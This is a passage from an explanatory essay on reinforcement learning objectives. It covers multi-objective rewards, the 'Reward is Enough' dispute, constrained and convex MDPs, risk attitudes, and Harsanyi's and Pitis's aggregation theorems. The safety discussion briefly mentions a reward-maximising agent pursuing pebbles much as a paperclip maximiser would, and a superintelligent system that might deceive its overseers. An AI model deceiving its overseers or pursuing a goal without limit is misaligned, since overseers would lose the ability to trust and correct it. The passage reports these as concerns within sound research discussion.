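The reason is that the direct return from planet B has a 90% chance of success, which is above the threshold, and is faster than the indirect return, but flying direct both ways succeeds in only 81% of missions. To choose correctly at B, the algorithm would have to account for the ships that never reached it. This goal therefore violates the independence axiom, under which those ships would be irrelevant to the choice at B.

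Noise was a second problem. The threshold is a sharp cut-off, so a few lucky missions can make a bad policy look acceptable. Gradually reducing the learning rate to zero removed most of this noise, but then the standard algorithm chose the wrong policy in all 20 runs. The researchers also tried three remedies. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 that ended with the best policy:

| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
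|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for every failed mission | 10 | 20 |
| Estimates of results in missions that never reach the current planet | 15 | 20 |
| Choice between all nine policies at the start | 14 | 20 |

None of the remedies is general. The penalty worked because it gave the ship at B information about how risky its outward trip had been. It failed in all 20 runs when the researchers added an extra stop, which delayed the penalty. The second remedy also failed in all 20 runs after they changed the travel times so that a different policy was best. Choosing between complete policies avoids the problem, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding and colleagues suggest methods that adjust a whole policy directly, but most of these produce randomised policies.

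In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) examined how much of the Pareto front an algorithm finds when it is trained repeatedly with different weights. They tested weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarisation, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. In the courier example, with an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of 0.5 each, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for the bridge round, (4, 4), and 5 for each of the others, so this rule can select the bridge round.

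Their first environment was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine gets more valuable treasure by travelling further. They used a version with ten policies on the Pareto front, eight of which no weighted sum can select. On average over ten trials with 11 pairs of weights, linear scalarisation found 2 of the ten policies and Chebyshev scalarisation found 3. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies in a single run without using weights, found 9.

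The difference was small when measured by hypervolume, a common measure of success. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the policies dominate, down to some reference point. The two policies found by linear scalarisation scored 777.66, which is 97% of the 801.84 scored by the full front of ten.

Whether the missing policies matter again depends on the order of averaging. Linear scalarisation found the nearest treasure, with a discounted return of (1, −1), and the furthest, with (18.61, −8.64), where the second number is minus the time. Another policy on the front has a return of (13.71, −8.33). Mixing the two extremes can give the same average treasure in about 6.5 units of time instead of 8.33. A user who averages first and accepts randomisation therefore loses nothing by having only the extremes, but a user who needs a medium treasure on every trip is worse off without the missing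 policies.

In the second environment, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shape. Linear scalarisation did better than Chebyshev scalarisation, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. From 64 combinations of weights, linear scalarisation found 12 policies and Chebyshev found 9, according to the results table (14 and 11 in the text). The true Pareto front is unknown, and Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states. So Chebyshev scalarisation isn't reliably better, even though it can in principle select policies that weighted sums miss. Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should concentrate on algorithms that learn many policies in one run, but their evidence comes from a single small environment.

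### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published *Reward is Enough*, which argues that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single-number reward is not enough for this. When readers asked whether this attacked a straw man, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley answered on the Alignment Forum that Silver and his co-authors explicitly define reward as a scalar. They added that Sutton had told them after one of their talks in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

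The two sides disagree about what a scalar can express. Silver and his co-authors write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, tradeoffs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss solutions like (4, 4), and that a scalar can't represent lexicographic priorities. According to the Alignment Forum post, a nonlinear function can produce a scalar reward, but the agent would receive no reward until the end of an episode, since a total might pass a threshold and later fall below it.

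That last objection is too strong. The firm could reward the robot after every step with the change in utility, as in Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent rewards, and take points away if the total fell back. The robot would still need to know the running totals. So a scalar reward can express any utility of returns if it is allowed to depend on the history. Vamplew and colleagues are right, though, that it can't express a nonlinear utility of expected returns.

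Each side also claims its theory is more general. Silver and his co-authors call multi-objective learning a specialised problem whose solutions may not generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so an algorithm for vectors covers scalars too. This is true of the algorithms, but a vector reward alone doesn't determine which policy is best. Once the firm applies a utility function to each day's return, it is maximising expected utility again.

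The argument about changing goals favours vectors more clearly. A robot that has received only a weighted total has no record of how much came from each bank, so if the firm changes the weights, the robot has to learn from new rewards. A multi-policy algorithm that has recorded both components can switch almost at once. Defenders of scalar reward could reply that engineers can vary the weights during training and show the robot the current ones. That would work for weights the engineers had thought of, but they would still have to measure the components separately. Vectors don't help with an objective that nobody measured, such as noise. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a newly discovered objective may require changes to the system itself. The forum post also concedes that multi-objective learning generally needs more computation, and that the amount grows with each added objective.

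*Reward is Enough* suggests that a squirrel's reward might be survival time, reproductive success or freedom from pain. Vamplew and colleagues agree that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, but say that the resulting animals pursue many goals. Even for salt, the body has separate signals from taste, digestion and the concentration of the blood. They argue that dopamine isn't an overall reward signal, because the brain releases it when a reward is better than expected. One brain region may represent different goods on something like a common scale, but their relative values change, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal.

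This is good evidence that animals learn from several signals, but weaker evidence against a single utility function, because a utility function can also assign a higher value to food when the animal is hungry. If selection for one quantity produced animals with many drives, maximising a scalar might produce an artificial agent with many internal rewards. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable, but think it is more practical to design the separate rewards directly.

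Vamplew and colleagues object most strongly on safety grounds. *Reward is Enough* describes an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects, and so learns to use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company. They compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent system turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They want designers to include safety and ethics as separate objectives, and to have the system ask a human when it meets an unfamiliar tradeoff. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

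A designer could also account for safety in a scalar reward, by subtracting a penalty from the pebble reward, and could just as easily leave it out of a vector. The better argument for vectors is that people can inspect them. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a household robot why it broke a vase. A robot with one overall value can only report that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. If it keeps separate values, it can report that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner can decide whether the robot misjudged that risk or gave it too much weight.

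Even this doesn't require the robot to learn its behaviour from a vector. Since evaluation works component by component, engineers can train a policy on a weighted sum and still estimate each objective separately. They would see the risk to the dog either way, but would have to retrain the robot after changing the weights. Vamplew and colleagues expect separate objectives to make an advanced system easier to oversee, though they acknowledge that a superintelligent one might deceive its overseers.

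## Constraints, risk and other objectives beyond expected reward

A courier firm that doesn't want to weigh near misses against delivery time can set a limit on near misses and ask for the fastest robot that stays within it.

### Constrained MDPs

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has several reward functions, r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. The designer wants the highest expected return on r₀ that keeps the expected return on each other reward rᵢ at or above a threshold θᵢ. The thresholds apply to averages, so a limit of one near miss per thousand trips doesn't rule out a near miss on any particular trip.

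The reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right:

| State and action | r₀ | r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0, only the first step counts. Suppose the robot starts on the left with probability 0.8 and the expected r₁ must be at least 0. If the robot stays on the left with probability p, then

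expected r₀ = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2

expected r₁ = −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2.

A robot that always moves earns 1 on r₀ but breaks the constraint, with −0.6 on r₁, while one that always stays meets the constraint but earns only 0.2 on r₀. The best policy has to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. It stays with probability 0.75, which earns 0.4 on r₀ and brings the expected r₁ to 0.

The best p also depends on where the robot is likely to start. It would always have to stay on the left if it always started there, but it could always move if it started there at most half the time. So what a robot on the left should do depends on how often it would have started on the right, much as the best route home in Space Traders depended on ships that never arrived.

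Szepesvári acknowledges that people are reluctant to accept randomisation in fields like autonomous driving, where they want to know who is accountable for a decision. But with deterministic policies, even deciding whether the constraints can be met is NP-hard. Suppose a town has N places and a robot earns 1 each time it leaves the depot and nothing otherwise. A robot that comes back to the depot every N steps has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γᴺ). A minimum and a maximum constraint can together require exactly this return. A deterministic robot meets them only if it visits every place once before coming back, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

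### Why a fixed price doesn't work

A natural way to handle a constraint is to penalize violations by training on the single reward r₀ + λr₁, where the weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. In the two-state example, moving right from the left state then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the robot always moves and breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it always stays and earns only 0.2 on r₀.

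The optimal multiplier is 1, which makes moving and staying equally good. Every policy, including the one that always moves, then has a combined return of 0.4, so maximising this reward doesn't single out the best policy.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob chooses at random, all her strategies do equally well, but only choosing at random protects her if Bob changes his strategy. Similarly, an algorithm can keep changing λ during training, raising it when the robot breaks the constraint and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári argues that λ has to adjust faster than the policy. In his simulation, the policy then settled at the right probability, but kept swinging between the two extremes when λ adjusted more slowly. He says nearly all CMDP papers that use two learning speeds have them the wrong way round. This is a serious charge to base on a noiseless simulation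 with one state and two actions, and he says he has not seen a complete analysis of his own version.

The firm never chose an exchange rate between r₀ and r₁, but its threshold implies one. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 would let the robot move more often and earn 0.1 more on r₀, so at the margin the firm gives up one unit of r₀ for each unit of r₁. If moving right earned 2 instead of 1, the same threshold would imply a rate of 2. A firm that uses the same threshold in every town may therefore give up more r₀ in some towns than in others for the same gain in safety.

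Szepesvári reads the reward hypothesis partly as advice to focus on single-objective problems because progress will be fastest there. That advice could be sound even though no fixed reward solves this CMDP.

### Constraints and the vNM axioms

Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate independence, as the fixed collision threshold did. Suppose the firm wants the highest expected r₁ while keeping the expected r₂ at or above 0, and prefers anything that meets this constraint to anything that doesn't:

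| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

The firm prefers A to B. But when it mixes each equally with C, C's safety margin makes up for B's shortfall, so both mixtures meet the constraint. The mixture with B earns more, so the firm now prefers it to the mixture with A.

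Constraints can violate continuity too. Let D be (2, 0), which the firm prefers to A, and let B again be the worst of the three. Any gamble between D and B with some chance of B has a negative expected r₂, so the firm likes it less than A. With no chance of B, the gamble is just D, which the firm likes more than A. So no probability of B makes the firm indifferent between the gamble and A, but continuity requires one.

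As with the collision threshold, the firm can still assign every policy a real number, so it keeps the second commitment and drops the third. A ban on a particular action, such as driving on the road, is much simpler to handle because the engineers can delete the action, which leaves an ordinary MDP.

### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure is the discounted list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, as in the proofs about Markov rewards above, scaled so that its entries add up to 1:

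d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

For the best policy in the two-state example, the entries are 0.6 for staying on the left, 0.2 for moving and 0.2 for staying on the right. Dividing 0.6 by the left state's total, 0.8, recovers the policy's probability of staying on the left, 0.75.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The attainable measures form a polytope whose corners belong to deterministic policies. A linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A constraint removes part of the polytope and creates new corners that belong to policies that randomise. Linear programming can find the best corner directly.

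### Convex MDPs

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) generalises this to minimising any convex function of the occupancy measure. The function might be the distance from an expert's occupancy measure, to make the robot imitate the expert, or the negative entropy, to make it explore as widely as possible. Other researchers describe such problems as maximising a concave utility.

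Suppose the robot surveys one of two streets each day and the firm wants it to divide its time equally between them. If x is the share of days on the first street, the firm can minimise x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest when x is 0.5. As with the fair coin toss between the north and south rounds, no fixed reward makes this division the only best one. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as the goal itself.

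They replace the fixed reward with a game. A convex function equals the highest of its tangents at every point, so a "cost player" chooses the slope of a tangent, which assigns a cost to each action in each state, and a "policy player" looks for a policy with low cost. While the costs stay the same, the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In one version of the game, the cost player uses the function's slope at the average of all past occupancy measures. In the two-street example, the reward for each street is then minus twice the share of past days the robot spent there, so the robot goes to the street it has visited less. It visits only one street on any given day, but the share of days it spends on each approaches one half. With suitable algorithms for both players, the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

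A scalar reward is enough here only because it keeps changing. The learner still receives one number per step, as in the fifth commitment, but the firm's goal isn't an expected utility, because tossing a coin to choose between the streets is better than going to either one for certain.

This kind of goal scores the average over possible runs, so a robot that tosses a coin once and then surveys the same street for a year scores the same as one that alternates. Scoring the average makes more sense for a large fleet, where about half the robots would be on each street. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) connects the two-player game to this case, in which an action's reward depends on what the whole population does.

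A changing reward also makes learning harder, since the algorithm has to estimate the current policy's occupancy measure before it can calculate the reward. Most earlier theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that there were few states or that the algorithm could already evaluate every action accurately. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) removes both assumptions for environments that a small set of known features can describe. One of its algorithms reuses data from earlier policies and needs a number of practice runs proportional to 1/ε² (ignoring logarithmic factors) to come within ε of the best policy, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many runs. The rate is the same for ordinary rewards in such environments, so giving up a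 fixed reward need not make learning slower in this respect.

### Uncertainty about the reward

A firm may also want varied behaviour because it doesn't know which reward is right. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) replace the single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. They draw several actions independently from the policy, score the set by its best action under each reward function, and average the scores.

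Suppose half of the firm's customers want a morning delivery and half an evening one. The booking program makes two independent suggestions, and scores 1 if at least one suits the customer. If it suggests the morning with probability q, its average score is

1 − ½(q² + (1 − q)²).

Always suggesting the morning scores 0.5, while choosing at random scores 0.75, the maximum. With only one suggestion, every value of q would score 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for any number of equally likely reward functions that each reward a different action, the only optimal policy with two or more draws chooses each of those actions equally often. A more common method is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward, but the optimal policy then occasionally takes even terrible actions.

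This is compatible with expected utility. If an outcome consists of the two suggestions and the customer's wishes, the score is an ordinary utility. Randomising is best only because the program draws its suggestions independently. If it could coordinate them, it would offer one morning and one evening slot and always score 1. Similarly, the agents trained to accept shutdown randomised only when they couldn't see their earlier choices.

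### Attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble's average is 5.5. The square root of the return can represent this preference, since it gives the reliable option a utility of √5 (about 2.24) and the gamble an expected utility of ½√11 (about 1.66). Any concave function of the return expresses some aversion to risk, and a firm that maximises the expected value of such a function satisfies all four vNM axioms.

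Other attitudes to risk don't fit expected utility. Suppose the firm scores each option by its average return minus three times the variance. A coin toss between 0 and 1 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25, which is worse than getting 0 for certain. But the firm prefers 1 to 0, so by independence it should prefer the coin toss to a certain 0. A firm that judges routes by the average of their slowest 10% of trips, a measure called conditional value at risk, also violates independence. It prefers the canal to the market, but if both routes carried the same 10% chance of an hour's delay, it would be indifferent between them.

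An agent penalised for variance may also need memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. With the same penalty of three times the variance, always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.75, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, and so scores 1, but the agent must remember the first reward to do this.

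Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to temporal γ-indifference, the condition that the Markov Reward Theorem adds to the vNM axioms, and suggest enlarging the state. If the state includes the first reward, an ordinary reward can make the best policy optimal. But no addition to the state lets such a reward reproduce the firm's full ranking, because the variance penalty also violates independence.

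For utilities of return, the remaining obstacle is the fourth commitment, which requires the objective to be a sum of Markov rewards. If utility is the square root of return, the first point of reward adds 1 to utility and the second adds only 0.41, so the right reward for a delivery depends on the running total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all sequences of states and actions identically, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So no Markov reward can turn the original return into its square root, its logarithm or the other standard risk-averse utilities.

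The theorem also covers sequences that cannot occur in the environment. In an environment that branches like a tree, the robot's position reveals its whole history, so a Markov reward can express any function of the return. Skalse and Abate reply that designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not carry over to a different environment.

Their result also depends on a fixed discount factor. Suppose the firm doesn't discount deliveries and its utility for G of them is 1 − 2⁻ᴳ, so one delivery is worth ½, two are worth ¾ and three are worth ⅞. This is an exponential utility, one of the standard forms of risk aversion. The robot gets these totals if each delivery earns a reward of ½ and then multiplies all later rewards by ½. The Markov Reward Theorem allows discounts that depend on the transition, so this firm satisfies all its conditions and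 its robot doesn't need to count deliveries.

### What the robot could have done

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. For example, a robot may be required to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does return. They describe such a task with a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. For instance, the firm could deduct a point whenever the robot enters a street from which no route leads back to the depot.

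In any one town, a Markov reward can rank policies the same way the task does, because the engineers can list the streets with no way back. If the council made a bridge one-way, that list would be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward gives the task's ranking in every environment, unless the task doesn't depend on the environment.

Such instructions can be safer than rules about what actually happens. An engineer who trains a robot in an imperfect simulation may underestimate the danger of a street next to a canal. Telling the robot to avoid places from which it could quickly end up in the water leaves more room for error than telling it to stay out of the water.

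Skalse and Abate argue that listing the relevant states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to pursue goals in unknown environments. But some learning algorithms build a model of the environment as they go. A robot with a good enough map could compute whether it can still reach the depot, and the engineers could include the result in its state. The same penalty would then work in every town. Modal tasks therefore call for care in choosing what the state includes, but they don't conflict with expected utility.

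### Comparing ways to state an objective

| Objective | One real number per policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of each history's return, then average | Yes | Yes |
| Modal reward in a known environment | Yes | Yes |
| Average return minus a variance penalty | Yes | No |
| Highest average return within a constraint | Yes | No |
| Nonlinear concave function of the occupancy measure | Yes | No |
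| Strict priorities over all lotteries | No | No |
| Pareto dominance | No | No |

Most of these alternatives to expected reward therefore still reduce each policy to a single number.

Vector rewards can distinguish policies that no scalar Markov reward can. Bowling and colleagues credit Miura (2022) with showing that multidimensional Markov rewards are strictly more expressive than scalar ones. The firm discussed earlier, for example, wants its robot to keep left in one of two streets and right in the other, in either order. Suppose one reward counts the times the robot keeps left and another counts the times it keeps right. The two acceptable policies have totals of (1, 1), while the others have (2, 0) and (0, 2). Requiring a total of at least 1 on each reward picks out exactly the acceptable policies. The thresholds are needed because the vector alone doesn't determine which totals are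 acceptable. Bowling and colleagues add that any such gain in expressivity means violating at least one of their axioms.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms for stating an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may randomise but can't use memory. Thirteen of the formalisms give each policy a real number, while the other four let the designer order policies directly, which allows strict priorities. All 17 rank every pair of policies, so none can express a preferential gap.

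Utility functions over whole trajectories are one of the 17, and several others are special cases of them, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic formulas. But they can't express every objective that scores a policy with a single number. Suppose the firm wants to average exactly five deliveries a day, so it scores each policy by the negative of the squared difference between the policy's average and 5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between no deliveries and ten then scores higher than choosing either for certain. Expected utility can't produce this ranking.

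No formalism in the comparison is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Reward machines, temporal logic, long-run average rewards, bonuses for randomness, and Markov rewards passed through a nonlinear function after averaging (as in the five-deliveries example) can each express a task that the other four can't. Some formalisms can express everything that the others can, but the researchers suspect that no algorithm can optimise any of these in general. They also point out that many methods for learning a reward from human judgments assume that a Markov reward fits the person's goal. If a firm's goal is to limit its average number of near misses, such a method will still produce a reward function, but that function won't match the goal, however much data the method has.

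## Combining several objectives into one

Suppose the firm's overall preferences and each of its objectives satisfy all four vNM axioms. An objective can be a quantity such as safety, or the preferences of one of the people the robot serves. The economist John Harsanyi proved that one further condition makes the combined utility a weighted sum.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three conditions:

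- Each objective ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms, so objective i has a utility function Vᵢ.
- The combined ranking also satisfies the vNM axioms, so it has a utility function V.
- Pareto indifference: if every objective ranks two lotteries equally, the combined ranking does too.

There are then fixed weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery L,

V(L) = c + w₁V₁(L) + … + wₙVₙ(L).

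With finitely many outcomes, the proof takes a few lines of linear algebra. Each utility function is a list of numbers, one per outcome. Subtracting one lottery's probabilities from another's gives a list d whose entries add up to 0, and every list whose entries add up to 0 is a multiple of some such d. An objective ranks the two lotteries equally exactly when its list is perpendicular to d, meaning that its utilities, multiplied by the matching entries of d, add up to 0. Pareto indifference therefore requires V to be perpendicular to every list that is perpendicular to both (1, 1, …, 1) and all the Vᵢ. This means V must be a weighted sum of the Vᵢ and (1, 1, …, 1), which supplies the constant.

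The weights can be zero or negative. Pitis accepts this because the combined ranking may need to reverse a sociopath's preference between two options when everyone else is indifferent. Guaranteeing positive weights requires assuming that the combined ranking favours any option that is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. The weights also may not be unique. If energy use is always proportional to delivery time, the firm can move weight from one to the other without changing any ranking.

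Suppose each bank of the river cares only about its expected number of deliveries. A firm that applies min(x, y) to each day's deliveries then violates Pareto indifference, because it prefers a reliable five deliveries on each bank to a fair coin flip that chooses between the north and south rounds. A firm that averages each bank's deliveries before taking the minimum violates independence. Only a weighted sum satisfies both conditions, and no weighted sum selects the bridge round.

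### Choosing the weights

The theorem assumes the firm already has a combined ranking. It proves that weights exist, but an undecided firm can't use it to choose them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to find the weights for combining several people's utilities. Suppose a firm serves two customers, Ann and Bob, and gives each person's best delivery a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. If the firm finds an outcome where Ann gets her best delivery and Bob his worst as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance that both get their best and a 0.6 chance that both get their worst, Ann's weight is 0.4 and Bob's is 0.6. The firm therefore has to make a judgment about Ann and Bob before it can set the weights.

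The effect of equal weights depends on where each scale starts and stops, so they aren't a neutral default. Suppose the engineers score speed from 0 for the slowest delivery (30 minutes) to 1 for the fastest (10 minutes), and safety as 0 for a near miss and 1 for none. With equal weights, a near miss lowers the total score as much as 20 extra minutes of delivery time. If a closed street raises the slowest time to 50 minutes and the engineers rescale, a near miss lowers the score as much as 40 extra minutes.

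When each objective is a person's well-being, the weights also seem to compare how much each person gains. Harsanyi held that anyone who meets his conditions must act as if they could make such comparisons, even if they lack the facts to do so. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Broome thinks the theorem presupposes these comparisons, and Jeffrey thought they followed from it. They argue that both are wrong because the weights only convert each person's utilities into units of the combined scale. If the firm also assumes impartiality, so that swapping Ann's level of well-being with Bob's makes an outcome neither better nor worse, it can use the same utility function for both of them with equal weights. No similar principle applies to speed and safety, because their levels can't be swapped.

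Even then, the firm is adding utilities, which may not be amounts of well-being. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection to Harsanyi's use of the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest total well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being, as it could be for people averse to risk. Giving Ann and Bob 5 units each produces a total utility of about 4.47, while giving one of them 10 and the other nothing produces about 3.16, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Engineers who add up customers' satisfaction scores therefore can't appeal to Harsanyi unless the expected scores rank gambles as those customers would.

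### Shared probabilities

The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Suppose the firm offers a free delivery to Ann if the market is clear tomorrow and to Bob if it is crowded. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance it will be clear, and Bob thinks there is a 90% chance it will be crowded. If a free delivery has a utility of 1 for each of them, both are indifferent between this offer and a guaranteed utility of 0.9 each. But the offer produces a total utility of 1 whether the market is clear or crowded, while the guaranteed benefits produce 1.8. A firm that weights Ann and Bob equally therefore prefers the guaranteed benefits, whatever probabilities it assigns, which violates Pareto indifference.

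Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler call the assumption of shared probabilities rather restrictive. Mongin and Pivato (2018) consider the problem more serious because the theorem doesn't extend well to Savage's framework, which economists treat as standard. They think this casts doubt on using the theorem for any purpose. Pitis suggests replacing everyone's probabilities with those of the agent that combines the preferences. This makes sense if the firm has a good traffic forecast and its customers are guessing. But the firm is then combining the preferences Ann and Bob would have if they believed the forecast, and Ann and Bob might reject the result.

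### Diamond's objection

In 1967 another economist, Peter Diamond, argued that the combined ranking shouldn't have to satisfy independence. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example, in which a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, A and B, and doesn't mind which of them gets it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving the good to A. Many people think the coin is better, because it gives both a fair chance. At the trial of a sailor named Holmes, who had helped to force passengers off an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841, the judge likewise said that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

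Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries don't make an allocation fairer. He argued that even if they did, chance has already distributed people's talents and circumstances, and he saw no reason why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Critics of lotteries also point out that once the coin has picked A, the government again faces a choice between A and B. If tossing the coin was better than choosing A before, it should still be better now, so the government would never stop tossing.

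Epstein and Segal answer that A and B no longer have equal claims after the toss, because both have had their chance. They replace independence with weaker axioms, under which the combined value is a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities. An example is the product of two people's expected utilities. Suppose health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, so that both expect 7 and the product is 49. Once the first person has won, though, the planned split gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30. A government that used the same function again would abandon its plan. It can avoid this by updating the function after the toss to

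u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂,

which gives 172 for the planned split and 156 for the alternative. The winner now has the larger weight, because the forgone result would have favoured the loser.

This reply avoids the problem of endless tossing. It also implies that luck at birth can replace a coin toss only if it has already affected the two people's claims to this particular good, and often it hasn't.

A defender of independence can instead count the fair draw as part of the outcome, as with regret in the Allais choices. If A and B themselves value a fair chance, their utilities reflect this and Harsanyi's theorem still applies. If only the government values it, the combined ranking satisfies independence but violates Pareto indifference. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on what utility function to give a future AI system, argues that the axioms deserve more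 trust than the intuition that there should be an extra term for equality. But Diamond's example is evidence against one of those axioms, so their plausibility isn't enough to decide between them and the intuition.

Giving each objective a fair chance matters when the objectives represent people, such as raters who disagree about which answers a language model should give, but it matters little for objectives such as speed and battery use.

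### The procrastinator

Time creates a different difficulty, even for a firm that accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions. Pitis illustrates it with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. There is only one state. A day of play has a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about playing today. A day of work has a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each objective is therefore a discounted sum of Markov rewards. With equal weights, the combined value of a plan is the sum of its values for play and work:

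| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing today adds 0.50 but delays the work, which lowers its value by 0.30. Playing tomorrow as well adds only 0.25 and lowers the value of the work by another 0.27. So the best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow.

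The next day, however, the agent faces the same choice. Playing again adds 0.50 and subtracts 0.30, so an agent that replans puts off work for another day. It does this every day and so always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, so no Markov reward on this single state can make "play once" the only optimal plan.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

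Pitis proves that the conflict is general. His theorem has four conditions:

1. Each objective and the combined ranking satisfy the vNM axioms.
2. Each objective and the combined ranking are dynamically consistent, so acting doesn't change how they rank plans for later steps.
3. The combined ranking satisfies Pareto indifference.
4. The method of combining works for any objectives that satisfy the first two conditions, and every objective can affect the result.

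If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no method of combining objectives meets all four conditions.

The proof compares two plans that begin with the same action. For two objectives, let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the plans' values after that action. By the first two conditions, the value of a plan is a reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. The reward for the shared action cancels out, so before the action the differences are γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂. By Harsanyi's theorem, the difference in combined value before the action is

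w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

One can also combine the objectives after the action and then apply the combined discount factor, γ, which gives

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

These must be equal. If the first objective ranks two plans equally and the second doesn't, D₁ is 0 and the equation reduces to w₂γ₂D₂ = γw₂D₂, so γ = γ₂. (Mixing policies can produce the tie. If the first objective places one policy between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle.) Swapping the two objectives gives γ = γ₁. The first three conditions therefore force both objectives to have the same discount factor, while the fourth allows them to differ. For the procrastinator, γ would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

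Discount factors that depend on the state and action don't help, because the proof applies to each state and action separately.

### Carrying the weights in the state

The calculation assumed that the weights are the same before and after the action. That follows from applying the vNM axioms to all prospects together, whatever happened earlier. Pitis drops this assumption and lets the weights depend on the agent's history. The two expressions then agree if each weight changes by the rule

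new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ/γ.

If γ is 0.9, the procrastinator's weight on work stays at 1, while its weight on play is multiplied by 5/9 each day. Work earns 0.30 every day. Play earns 0.50 on the first day, about 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. The agent therefore plays once and then works, and it never gains by changing this plan. Discounting these rewards by 0.9 per day gives the plan its original value of 3.20.

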